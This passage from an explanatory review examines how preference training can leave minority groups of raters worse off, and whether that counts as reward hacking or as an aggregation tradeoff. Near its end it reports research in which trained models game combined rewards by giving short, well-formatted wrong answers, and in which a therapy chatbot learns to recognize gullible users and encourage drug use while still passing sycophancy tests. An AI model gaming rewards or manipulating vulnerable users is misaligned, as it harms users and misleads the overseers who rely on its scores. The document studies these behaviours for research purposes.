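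These two groups have the same preferences, though. The setup lists the same features in a different order for each group and reorders the true reward weights to match, so both groups give every answer exactly the same reward. The conflict arises because the policy must apply one set of weights to both orderings. The experiment therefore shows that training can fit one group worse than another even when their preferences are identical.

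A variant in the paper's appendix is closer to the problem of a divided rater pool. The features are the same for both groups, but the true reward weights differ, so the groups have different tastes and the policy can't distinguish between them. The paper's second measure, the *reward error*, is useful here because it shows how far the policy falls short of a group's own best policy. It is the value the group places on its favorite answer minus the value it places on the policy's top choice, averaged over prompts.

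In this variant, the robust form of direct preference optimization had the lowest worst-group reward error overall. The results differed for a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO). Direct preference optimization can push h up without limit when the recorded choices for a pair all go the same way, whereas IPO penalizes the squared distance between h and a target of 1/(2β). When the groups differed in difficulty, robust IPO had a lower worst-group fitting loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

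Even with these shortfalls, both groups appear to do better than they would under a uniform reference policy, which chooses among the eight answers at random. The worst reward errors in the plots are roughly 0.1 or less, while the paper's formulas imply that random choice would leave either group a little over 1 point short of its best.

### Survey answers from five countries

The larger experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. For each question, the dataset gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. The researchers used data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. Each prompt named a country and asked for the opinion of people there.

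The researchers first trained the model with supervised fine-tuning to give each country's most popular option, and used the result as the reference policy. For preference training, they paired that option, as the winner, with another chosen at random. They then compared ordinary IPO with robust IPO over five seeds.

Robust IPO had a lower fitting loss for the worst-fitted country and a smaller gap between the best- and worst-fitted countries. It also had a higher worst-country reward accuracy (the share of test pairs for which training had favored the more popular option), although both methods were at around 70 to 75%.

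The improvement in accuracy is hard to distinguish from noise. The test set held only a tenth of each country's data, about 30 to 70 questions per country. With 57 questions and an accuracy of 72%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, and averaging over seeds reduces it only if the seeds use different test questions. Some of the improvement may also come from differences in training settings. Robust IPO's learning rate started twice as high as ordinary IPO's, and it fell when the worst country's loss stopped improving, whereas ordinary IPO's rate depended on the average loss.

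No independent replication seems to have appeared, but later papers have built on the objective. *FairPO* (2025) uses it for fair multi-label learning, and *TPO* (2026) adds protection against shifts in each group's prompts and preferences.

### Small groups and badly fitted groups

Of the five countries, the model fitted groups 2 and 5 worst. The paper doesn't say which countries these are, but it and the authors' slides list all five in the same order. If the numbering follows that order, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan.

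| Country, in the order listed | Questions | Share of the data | Share after reweighting by size | Change in weight under robust IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nigeria | 572 | 22.5% | 20% | down |
| 2. Egypt | 570 | 22.4% | 20% | up |
| 3. India | 376 | 14.8% | 20% | down |
| 4. China | 309 | 12.2% | 20% | down |
| 5. Japan | 712 | 28.0% | 20% | up |

On this reading, the country with the most data was among the worst fitted, and the country with the least was among the better fitted. Reweighting by size would have shifted weight from Egypt and Japan to India and China, which were already fitted better. The researchers didn't test this on the survey data.

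A badly fitted group can be any size, and more data from it may not help much if a lack of data isn't the cause. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the original language model, since groups 2 and 5 already had the lowest accuracy before preference training began. The questions may also have contributed, since the countries didn't all answer the same number, and some may have had more questions on which two options were almost equally popular.

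### Whether any country ended up worse off

Ordinary training left no country worse off than the reference policy, as measured by fitting loss. With β at 0.01, IPO's target for h is 50. Under the reference policy h is zero, so every country starts with a loss of 50², or 2,500. By the end of training, the worst-fitted country's loss on test questions was roughly 1,600 to 2,000 under both methods, and the other countries' losses were lower.

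The improvement is larger than it may sound. The average of (h − 50)² can fall below 2,500 only if h is positive on average. A loss of 2,000 requires an average h of at least 5.3, so the odds of the popular option against the alternative rose by a geometric average of at least about 200 times. The odds could still have fallen on individual questions.

The evidence on accuracy is less complete. *Log-probability accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the model gives the popular option a higher probability than the alternative. The lowest accuracy among the five countries rose under both methods, but accuracy could still have fallen in a country that started well above the lowest. Ramesh and colleagues plot the final accuracy for every country only under robust IPO. The scale of that plot runs from 80% to 100%, while the scale for the starting accuracies runs from 50% to 80%.

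In the survey experiment, the model's predictions for the worst-fitted countries improved less under ordinary training than under robust training. The experiment measured only how well the model predicts a country's answers. Nobody in the five countries judged the model's output, and someone in Egypt might care very little whether a chatbot can name the most popular Egyptian opinion about social media.

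The training data also leave out any minority within a country. Suppose 55% of people choose one option and 45% another. Every comparison between the two favors the first, just as it would if the country were unanimous, and the target of 50 for h pushes the model toward giving the first option almost every time. If the reference policy had given the two options 55% and 45% of the time, people in the 45% who wanted the model to reflect their view would be worse off in absolute terms, even though the country's fitting loss would improve.

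## Measurements on human ratings and on released language models

To measure how much a real group gains or loses from training, researchers need its members' ratings of everything the policy might give them. Nobody has such ratings for every answer a chatbot could write, but Brodkey and colleagues found them for coffee.

### Four coffees and 3,369 people

In the Great American Coffee Taste Test, a public dataset, people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. A policy here serves each coffee with some probability. Brodkey and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and treated them as utilities, so they could calculate how much any group values any policy.

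The untrained reference policy served each coffee a quarter of the time. The trained policies had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from it, so they could serve a single coffee at most about 73% of the time. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison between two coffees. The coffee the person had rated higher won, and a coin flip settled ties. The training methods had access to these choices but not to the ratings. For each of 100 splits of the data, the researchers trained on nine tenths of the people and measured utility with the ratings of the remaining tenth.

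They examined the whole sample and five overlapping subgroups:

| Group | People | Share of the sample | Tastes compared with everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,369 | 100% | |
| Aged 45 or over | 483 | 14% | opposed |
| Women | 759 | 23% | opposed |
| Self-rated coffee expertise of 1 to 4 | 815 | 24% | opposed |
| Has children | 767 | 23% | similar |
| Works from home | 1,424 | 42% | similar |

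The last column comes from a separate sample of 375 people. For each pair of coffees, the researchers subtracted the share of a group that preferred one coffee from the share that preferred the other, then correlated these margins with the margins for everyone. "Opposed" means the correlation was negative.

Nash learning trains one policy for everyone. The researchers' method can either treat everyone as a single group and do the same, or adapt the policy to each person's groups. The table shows the distortion for whichever group did worst. A distortion of 1 would mean that the policy did as well for that group as the group's own best fixed mix of coffees.

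| Policy | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 |
| Their method, with everyone pooled | 1.25 |
| Untrained reference | 1.12 |
| Their method, conditioned on groups | 1.08 |

Both methods that trained one policy for everybody raised the whole sample's average utility above the reference but lowered it below the reference for several subgroups, as measured with real people's ratings.

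The paper shows the subgroups' results only in graphs, but the worst-group figures imply a minimum size for the largest loss. A group's best fixed mix is the same whichever policy it receives, so its utility is inversely proportional to its distortion. The group that did worst under Nash learning had a distortion of about 1.28, and under the reference no group's was above about 1.12. That group's utility therefore fell by roughly 12% or more. For the pooled version of the researchers' method, the same calculation gives 10%. (Both figures are approximate because the distortions are averages over many runs, and the percentages depend on counting the lowest rating as zero.)

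For the sample as a whole, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.005, almost as good as any fixed mix could achieve. The subgroups therefore lost because everybody got the same mix, which suited the average drinker but not them, rather than because the method misjudged what people liked on average.

Brodkey and colleagues also varied the limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference between 0.05 and 1, while holding each group's benchmark fixed. As the limit loosened, Nash learning's distortion fell for the whole sample but rose for the three groups with opposed tastes: people aged 45 or over, women and people with less expertise. Because the benchmarks were fixed, higher distortion means lower utility, so harder optimization raised utility for the sample as a whole but lowered it for these groups.

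This result doesn't require perfectly consistent choices. When the researchers simulated noisier choices, with a Bradley-Terry temperature of 4, the worst-group distortion was still 1.27 for Nash learning and 1.23 for the pooled method.

The study can't show how often groups end up worse off. The researchers chose the subgroups by judgment, partly because those subgroups' tastes differed from the sample's, and had explored the data before setting aside the 375 people, which is why they call the study exploratory. They also had to assume that a one-point difference in rating means the same for every person and everywhere on the scale.

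It is also much simpler than a chatbot, with four options, one "prompt" and no language model. Its reference policy gives all its answers equally often, which a real one would rarely do. The average that rose was of the true utilities, not of a learned reward, because neither Nash learning nor the pooled method fits a single reward to the comparisons.

### Adapting the policy to each person's groups

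The group-conditioned policy had lower distortion than the reference in all six groups, so every group gained from training. Using it requires knowing which groups a person belongs to and having a way to handle people who belong to several. A 50-year-old woman who works from home is in four of the six groups but gets only one mix of coffees. With five subgroups, training a separate policy for every combination would divide people into as many as 32 sets, some of them very small.

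The method instead keeps one mix and one weight for each group. All the mixes start at the reference policy. For each person in the training data, it does the following:

1. It blends the mixes of all the groups to which the person belongs, using the groups' weights. This blend is the current policy for that person.
2. The person compares two options.
3. Each of the person's groups shifts its mix toward the winner and away from the loser, within the KL limit.
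4. A group's weight rises if its mix favored the winner over the loser more strongly than the blend did, and falls if it favored the winner less strongly.

The final policy averages the blends from every round of training.

Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for all groups at once. Averaged over the members of any group, no fixed mix that obeys the KL limit can beat the policy in pairwise comparisons by more than a small error. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so small groups get a weaker guarantee. Adding groups weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the number of groups affects the bound only through its logarithm.

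If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the result also bounds each group's distortion. With enough data, the bound is K(s), the factor that applies to Nash learning for the population as a whole. A group's distortion is close to 1 if nearly all its members share a favorite answer and the KL limit lets the policy give that answer almost every time.

This guarantee doesn't quite rule out an absolute loss. The reference is itself a fixed mix, so a group can't prefer it to the trained policy in pairwise comparisons by more than the error. But comparisons don't fully measure how strong people's preferences are. At a temperature of 1, for example, K(s) is 1.08, and a group's utility could in principle be almost 8% lower than under the reference.

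A group's average can also hide badly served members. In one of the paper's examples, three equally common types of people all want the same answer. The middle type belongs to both groups, and each of the other two types belongs to only one. If only the middle type gets that answer, each group receives half of its best possible utility, although two thirds of the people get nothing.

### Six answers to one question

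A companion study by Brodkey and colleagues used text instead of coffee and a language model instead of human raters. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas that varied in age, education, technical background and taste in prose. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents.

Here the untrained reference did worst, with a worst-group distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning, 1.35 for the pooled method and 1.07 for the group-conditioned policy. Two of the six answers were wrong (one was a myth about the wind carrying color up from the sea), and the reference gave one of them a third of the time. Few of the artificial respondents liked either one best, so almost any training that moved probability to the correct answers would help.

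This resembles Case 2 from the theory section, where training at first helped both groups by removing an answer nobody liked. Every coffee had supporters, so gains for the majority were more likely to come at a minority's expense. A language model presumably gives fewer plainly bad answers after supervised fine-tuning, which would leave less room for gains that everyone shares.

### Released models and survey answers

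Most before-and-after studies of released language models use opinion surveys instead of ratings. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center with those of American demographic groups. The groups that best matched models trained on human feedback were more liberal, educated and wealthy than those that best matched base models (models trained only to predict text). One of the models trained on human feedback, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons.

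As in the five-country experiment, agreement with a group's survey answers is not the same as the group's reward, because someone with strong political views may still prefer a chatbot that doesn't express political opinions. The comparison also includes every change made between the base model and the finished one, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, came closer to isolating the effect of preference training. They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, including most of the versions with supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training. In one test, a model read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Nigerian or Indian English and had to name the secret word. The base models were right about 5 to 8% of the time in every dialect.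 In one of the Mistral models, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Preference training then changed accuracy much less.

Speakers of all three dialects were better off than with the base model, but the gap between them grew from about 1 point to as much as 17, in favor of American English.

Ryan and colleagues did find a decline in Bengali. On a task that required finding the answer to a question in a short passage, all four chat models did worse in Bengali than their base models, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. The likely cause is a shortage of Bengali in the fine-tuning data, rather than a conflict between raters with different preferences. One of the datasets contained 71 Bengali examples and another contained none.

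For opinions, the researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They measured how much more closely a model agreed with Americans than with people elsewhere:

| Compared with | Llama 2, before training | Llama 2 Chat, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

These figures don't show that agreement with Jordanians, Chinese people or Nigerians fell, because the gap could widen even if agreement with both countries rose. Llama 2 Chat is the only model in the study that learned from human raters, but Meta never released its intermediate version, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from preference training. The other three chat models have public intermediate versions, but their preference data came from GPT-4.

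The results of these surveys also depend on how researchers obtain the model's answers. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Claude 3.5 questions from the World Values Survey. Its agreement with human answers was 51% when they sampled individual answers and 75% when they asked the model to state how people's answers would be distributed. They used a different agreement score from Ryan and colleagues, so the two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a 24-point difference between methods is a reason to be cautious about changes of a few points.

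### Fine-tuning or preference training?

*Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the values they expressed. Preference training on widely used datasets then changed those values little, because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets expressed similar values. Preference training on artificial data, where the answers differed more in values, did override those from fine-tuning.

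This fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that the answers raters compare often don't differ on the values that divide people. The small effects in released models may therefore reflect the datasets more than what preference training does when raters' preferences really conflict.

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model one-sided without any preference training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models on survey questions where majorities of two American groups, one of them very liberal Democrats, took opposite positions. Training on only one group's positions made the model's default answers collapse to that side and made the model harder to steer toward other perspectives through the prompt. A researcher who compared only the base and finished models might wrongly attribute such a change to preference training.

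Holding the earlier stages fixed avoids that mistake. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) generally gives two groups equal shares of the data in every stage except the last, where it varies their shares. Most of the models started the last stage with no strong lean toward either group, so a lean that appeared afterwards would come from that stage. The paper again measures agreement with a group's positions, not how much the group values the model's answers.

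### Training on ratings from different demographic groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They then used direct preference optimization to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters, with equal amounts of data from both groups in each pair.

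The models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the models trained on White raters' ratings scored higher on the same measure than those trained on Black raters'. All these differences were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

But GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' outputs, and the groups did not. It applied the same standard to all of them, though people had disagreed about that standard in the original ratings. Conservatives, for instance, had found the same answers more emotionally aware than liberals had. A model that GPT-4o-mini scores lower might therefore be what the group whose ratings it learned from wanted. And since each model learned from only one group, the experiment doesn't show what happens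 to a minority in a shared pool.

Sana and colleagues tested training on a shared pool of ratings, using the PRISM dataset, which records who gave each rating. Models trained on ratings from a demographically representative panel of 145 people followed a set of 75 principles better than models trained on the full pool. A representative sample of Americans wrote the principles, so the result concerns the American public as a whole. It can't show whether any minority preferred the new model to the one before training.

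### Learned reward and minority reward together

Two studies suggest that bias in a learned reward doesn't reliably predict the effect on users. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models align poorly with the opinions of several demographic groups. Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model used to train the chatbot Starling ranked countries much as Americans do (a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 with Gallup polls), but Starling's own ranking bore little relation to the reward model's. Questions about countries were probably rare in the training prompts, so the reward model's ranking had little chance to affect Starling.

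*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked the implicit reward of two small language models during training. This is a learned reward that direct preference optimization computes from changes in an answer's probability. The gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers rose for comparisons that reflected the majority's view, but was negative and kept falling for those that reflected the minority's. Since the gap starts at zero, training had moved the models away from the answers the minority preferred.

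That is direct evidence of movement in the wrong direction for the minority, but it doesn't measure how much worse off anyone was, because the implicit reward shows only how the probabilities changed. If the majority rejects the answers that the minority prefers, the minority's gap will almost automatically fall as the majority's rises, however much or little the minority cares.

No published study appears to have tracked both the learned reward and ratings from real minority raters during a deployed model's preference training. Collecting the ratings is feasible. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain talked with and judged 28 models, and some models' ranks shifted substantially with the rater's age. These rankings only compare models with one another. Detecting an absolute loss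 would require the same people to judge a model's answers from before and after preference training, and the developer would have to supply both versions and the reward model's scores.

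## Is it reward hacking or an aggregation tradeoff?

When training leaves a minority of raters worse off, the right fix depends on the cause. The term "reward hacking" suggests that the reward model measures people's preferences inaccurately, in which case better data or a better fitting method should help. If the measurements are accurate and people want incompatible things, improving them will only reproduce the loss. Developers then face an aggregation tradeoff, and have to decide whose preferences give way or whether different people should get different answers.

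### Arguments for each description

The learned reward is a proxy for how much people like the model's answers. When optimization raises the reward but some people like the answers less, it has harmed part of what the reward was meant to measure. This would also look like reward hacking to the developer, because the score keeps improving and, as in Case 2, early checks on the minority can look fine.

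A close parallel is the cleaning robot that earns reward for only one of the three rooms its owner cares about. A reward that gives a fifth of the raters a fifth of the weight doesn't leave them out, but one that gives them almost no weight because they happened to supply few comparisons nearly does. Usually nobody chose that weighting, so it seems odd to call the result a tradeoff. For example, when about 20 crowdworkers supplied 80% of Anthropic's comparisons, the weights depended largely on who did the most work.

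The argument for a tradeoff is that the raters disagree, so training for either group lowers the other's reward. In the opening example with the cheerful and plain answers, training for the majority cuts the minority's reward from 6.5 to 2, and training for the minority would do the same to the majority. If one outcome is hacking because a group of raters lost, so is the other, and the label wouldn't help the developer decide which to avoid.

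The formal definitions don't settle whether a case is reward hacking or an aggregation tradeoff. Under the broader definition, almost every pair of rewards is hackable, so that definition doesn't distinguish between cases. The narrower definition from Laidlaw and colleagues does, but it excludes Case 1, where the minority loses the most.

The developer's intentions also matter. If a developer set out to maximize the average, knew that a fifth of users would be worse off, and got that result, the result is not a malfunction, though someone might still object that the goal was unjust.

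Both arguments seem right but incomplete. Leaving the weights to chance is a real failing in how the developers set the goal, and a perfect optimizer would not correct it. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on which reward we treat as the true one.

### Treating every group's reward as possibly the true one

We can avoid picking a single true reward by treating every group's reward as a candidate. The loosest rule would then count any change as hacking if it leaves some group worse off. That rule is far too easy to satisfy, because if each of the 3,369 people in the coffee study counted as a group, almost any change in the mix of coffees would leave somebody worse off.

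The strictest rule would require every group to lose. That can't happen if the optimized reward R is a sum of the true group rewards with positive weights that stay the same on every prompt, because

change in R = Σ w_g × (change in group g's reward)

If every group's change were negative, the weighted sum of those changes would be negative too. So whenever training raises R, at least one group gains, whatever the weights are and however well the optimizer works. If the learned reward rises and every group loses, the learned reward can't be such a sum.

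Training on pooled preferences can leave raters worse off even when they all choose honestly and consistently. Suppose there are two equally large groups and four possible answers (the numbers are invented). One group values answers A, B, C and D at 4, 0, 1 and 0.5, and the other values them at 0, 4, 1 and 0.5. If raters see every pair equally often, C wins 67% of its comparisons, because each rater prefers it to two of the other three answers. A and B each win 50%, so the learned reward ranks C first. If the reference policy gives A and B 45% of the time each and C and D 5% each, the average value for each group starts at about 1.9. Training with the KL penalty weight β close to zero makes the policy answer C almost every time, which lowers that average to about 1 for both groups.

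The weights also have to stay fixed across prompts. Suppose one group supplies 90% of the comparisons on half the prompts and the other group supplies 90% on the rest. On each prompt, the group that supplies more comparisons gains 1 point from training and the other group loses 5. The weighted reward rises by 0.4 on every prompt, yet each group loses 2 points on average. This could happen in practice because different raters often handle different prompts. Both groups would then be worse off because the weights vary by accident, even if the reward model fitted each prompt perfectly.

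Something is wrong if every group loses, but there can be a problem even when one group gains. In the earlier example where the average reward falls, the majority still gains 0.05.

Whether a change is an improvement depends on how the groups are weighted. If the majority gains G and the minority loses L, the weighted sum rises only when the minority's weight is below G/(G + L). The table gives this break-even weight for the invented examples, each with a minority of 20% and β close to zero.

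| Example | Majority's gain | Minority's loss | Break-even weight for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 3.5 | 4.5 | 44% |
| Case 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 56% |
| Case 2 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 76% |
| Two answers, average reward falls | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9% |

In the first three rows, training looks like an improvement unless the minority is given more than twice its share of the weight. In the last row, it looks like an improvement only if the minority is given less than half its share, a weighting that would be hard to defend. These figures assume that a point of reward is worth the same to both groups. Doubling the minority's values in Case 1 would lower the break-even weight from 56% to 38%.

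### What the raters are there to do

Whether a weighting of raters is defensible depends on why the developers consulted them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence, or exercise authority. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, 20% prefer answer B, and the trained model always gives A, the minority's loss means something different under each role.

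If raters extend the designers' judgment, their job is to answer as the designers would. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened prospective raters partly by agreement with the researchers' rankings. If the designers want answer A, the raters who chose B made a mistake, and their displeasure with the trained model doesn't show that training failed. The result would be reward hacking if the designers themselves read the new answers and liked them less than the old ones. But designers may want the model to follow the community's judgment, and then the raters' disagreement matters.

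If raters provide evidence, whether this is reward hacking depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, the 20% may be wrong, or they may be the only raters who know the answer. If they are right, training has taught the model to give a false answer because it scores well, and "reward hacking" is a natural name for that. Coyne notes that people in a particular situation can sometimes foresee harms that others miss, so a varied pool of raters may matter more than a proportional one.

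The evidence may instead concern what the community thinks, for example about whether a phrase is offensive. In that case the 80/20 split is the finding, and Coyne recommends giving the reward model the percentage rather than a single verdict. That alone won't preserve the minority's view in the model's answers. A reward model that learns the 80% exactly still scores A above B, and with β close to zero the policy gives A every time.

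Raters with authority resemble what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their choices bind the designers because of whom the raters represent, even if no answer is correct. The minority has then lost a vote, and it may have reason to accept that loss, though the loss is real. Coyne observes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and each person sometimes wins. That doesn't help justify it to a group whose reward falls on topic after topic. The raters' authority also depends on the pool being random or representative and on the designers agreeing to follow its choices. Twenty prolific crowdworkers are not such a pool, so their majority gives nobody else a reason to accept a loss.

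Coyne defines "majoritarian collapse" as failing to account for minority preferences when ethics requires it. He traces it partly to developers giving raters the wrong role. The developers need the community's views or its authority, but they remove outliers and average away disagreement as if raters were only imitating the designers. He classes Ramesh and colleagues' robust method under the authority role because they justify it by equitable performance across groups.

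Developers may engage in what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", attributing decisions to independent raters while keeping much of the control themselves. Describing an unplanned loss as a tradeoff among raters could have the same effect, because it makes an accident of data collection sound like something the raters agreed on.

The right role for raters also varies by topic. Coyne would mostly let designers decide matters of style, consult the community about offensiveness, and give representative raters authority over whether a model should take sides in political controversies. On that view, designers should largely settle a conflict over cheerful and concise movie reviews, but the same numbers would be more troubling if the topic were politics. He recommends separate training pipelines for different qualities. He acknowledges that someone would still have to decide how much each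 quality counts, but that decision is implicit in a single reward anyway.

### Hacking when every reward is legitimate

Some researchers count a bad combination of good rewards as reward hacking. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on two rewards at once, one for solving a problem correctly and one for something easier, such as keeping the answer under 200 tokens. When they gave the rewards equal weight, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, stopped working through math problems and wrote bare guesses about 9 tokens long. It found a correct answer within four tries on 14% of test problems, compared with 48% after training for correctness alone.

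That 34-point gap is a shortfall, since the model had solved 14% before training and was no worse at math afterward. A larger model improved from 8% to 22% under the same combined reward. The clearer absolute losses came from a second reward that was itself faulty and was given for any negative final answer. Under that reward, accuracy fell from 14% to 3% in the smaller model and from 8% to 4% in the larger one.

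Li and colleagues say a combined reward exhibits hacking if, for every policy that scores best on it, some lower-scoring policy earns more true reward. This doesn't require an absolute loss. It is narrower than the definition of a hackable pair because it excludes two groups with the same favorite answer. But if the minority's reward is the true one, hacking occurs whenever the policy that is best on average isn't also best for the minority. By the same definition, max-min training would count as reward hacking if the majority's reward were the true one.

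Their theoretical model makes the dependence on the true reward explicit. A policy can pursue the easy reward, which it earns every time, or the hard one. Let ρ be the chance that it earns the hard reward when pursuing it, leaving aside answers that satisfy both. Training on a symmetric combination, such as the equal sum, settles on the easy reward whenever ρ is below 1 and the two rewards don't always go together. Li and colleagues then ask whether this counts as hacking:

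| Assumed true reward | It is hacking when |
|---|---|
| The hard reward alone | ρ > 0 |
| A weighted sum, with weight w_P on the hard reward and a smaller weight w_A on the easy one | ρ × w_P > w_A |

The same training and the same policy can count as reward hacking or not, depending on the true weights. Suppose ρ is 0.5. If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is reward hacking, because 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is greater than 0.1. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it isn't, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is less than 0.4.

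These rewards are criteria for a task, and the researchers could reasonably say that being right matters more than being brief, but groups of people have no such ranking. Li and colleagues leave to future work the case where several rewards are primary or none deserves priority, which is the usual situation with raters. Their remedy wouldn't transfer well either. It picks one reward as an anchor and gives credit for the others only when an answer satisfies the anchor, so one group's approval would become a condition for counting any other group's. The method anchors on the reward whose training moves the model least, so the privileged group might well be the one that the reference policy already served best.

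A related paper, *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), reports a failure that looks less like a conflict of aims. Training rewarded a model equally for correct answers, proper format and suitable length. Within five steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two points out of three. Correct answers in the right form would earn all three, but the model now produced them so rarely that training seldom reinforced them.

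Their test results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three math benchmarks, help to show whether accuracy had to fall:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| An existing method that adjusts the weights during training | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| The new method | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Fixed weights caused an absolute loss of 18 points in accuracy. The existing method beat fixed weights on all three criteria, so at least some of that loss was avoidable without giving up format or length. The new method, which gives more weight to rewards that lag behind, left all three criteria above their starting values. Its total is lower than under fixed weights, so saving some of the accuracy did reduce the gains in format and length.

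In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish disagreement among raters from reward hacking. They treat disagreement as a problem of deciding what to estimate, such as average utility, a subgroup's utility or a robust compromise. Hacking comes later, when optimization selects answers whose learned reward is too high relative to their true utility. This order makes sense, because a reward can't be judged too high until someone has chosen the target. If the target is the average, Case 1 isn't hacking. But the two problems are not independent, because disagreement among raters creates the error that optimization exploits when the Bradley-Terry fit represents many mild preferences as a strong one.

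### Four tests for a minority's loss

None of these papers offers a procedure for classifying a loss to a group of raters. The following four questions, which come from none of them, can at least separate cases that need different remedies:

1. Does the loss remain if the developers replace the learned reward with the exact weighted sum of the group rewards?
2. Could another policy have raised the average without harming the group?
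3. Did someone choose the weights, and do the data match them?
4. Does the group's reported reward fall, or only its welfare?

Replacing the learned reward with the exact sum isolates the effect of errors in the reward model. In Case 1 the learned reward is already exact, so the minority's loss comes from the conflict and the weights. In the two-answer example where the average falls, the exact sum favors the minority's answer, so the loss becomes a gain. A fair comparison should hold the KL divergence constant, not β. The learned gap between the two answers is more than ten times the true gap, so using the same β would optimize the learned reward much more aggressively.

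Another policy could nearly always have raised the average reward without harming the minority. If the reference policy gives every answer some probability, a small change can do this unless the two rewards are exact opposites. (With only two answers, any conflict makes them exact opposites.) It is therefore more informative to ask how much of the average gain was available without harm. With no limit on KL divergence, the best harmless policy achieves 34% of the possible gain in the opening example, 63% in Case 1 and 94% in Case 2. In Case 2, then, accepting the minority's whole loss added only the last 6% of the gain, and a developer who knew this would probably stop earlier or add a constraint. The opening example, where most of the gain requires harming the minority, is closer to a conflict that someone has to decide.

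The question about weights is who, if anyone, is responsible for them. If a developer chose the weights, published them and collected matching data, critics can dispute the choice. If the data don't match, the developer has failed to carry out its own decision. If nobody chose the weights, there is no decision to defend, even when the optimizer works perfectly. Counting comparisons doesn't fully verify that the data match the chosen weights. In the two-answer example, the minority supplies 20% of the data, but the learned reward ranks the answers as an exact weighted sum would if the minority's weight were below 9%.

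The welfare question is necessary because the other three take people's reports at face value. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice. A few, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

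Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while still treating everyone else appropriately. It scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In this setting, mixing ordinary safety data into training did little to prevent the behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data.

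Unlike the minorities in the earlier examples, this one has a higher reported reward, because its members approve of answers that harm them. If the reports count as rewards, the exact weighted sum also favors the harmful answers, no group appears to lose, and the break-even calculation shows no problem. Giving the susceptible users more weight would strengthen the incentive to manipulate them, and so would max-min training if their ratings were the lowest. The developers need information about these users' welfare that doesn't come from their ratings. We can call this case reward hacking without settling how to weigh one group against another.

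The therapy chatbot case also reverses the usual advice about personalization. In the coffee study, adapting to each person's groups removed the losses caused by serving everyone the same mix, but the chatbot could do its harm only because it adapted to each user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't target individual raters in this way. Their experiment used language models to play the users and judge much of the harm, so it shows that training can produce such a strategy, but not how often real users would reward it.

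### What the main results can answer

*MaxMin-RLHF* set the ratio of majority to minority raters in its Tulu2-7B experiment, so the weights were deliberate, although nobody proposed them as fair. The paper doesn't report a policy trained on an exact weighted sum of the groups' rewards, so the minority's apparent losses could come from conflicting tastes, errors in the pooled reward model, or both. GPT-4's choices alone aren't enough to calculate that sum, because they don't establish how much each simulated group cares.

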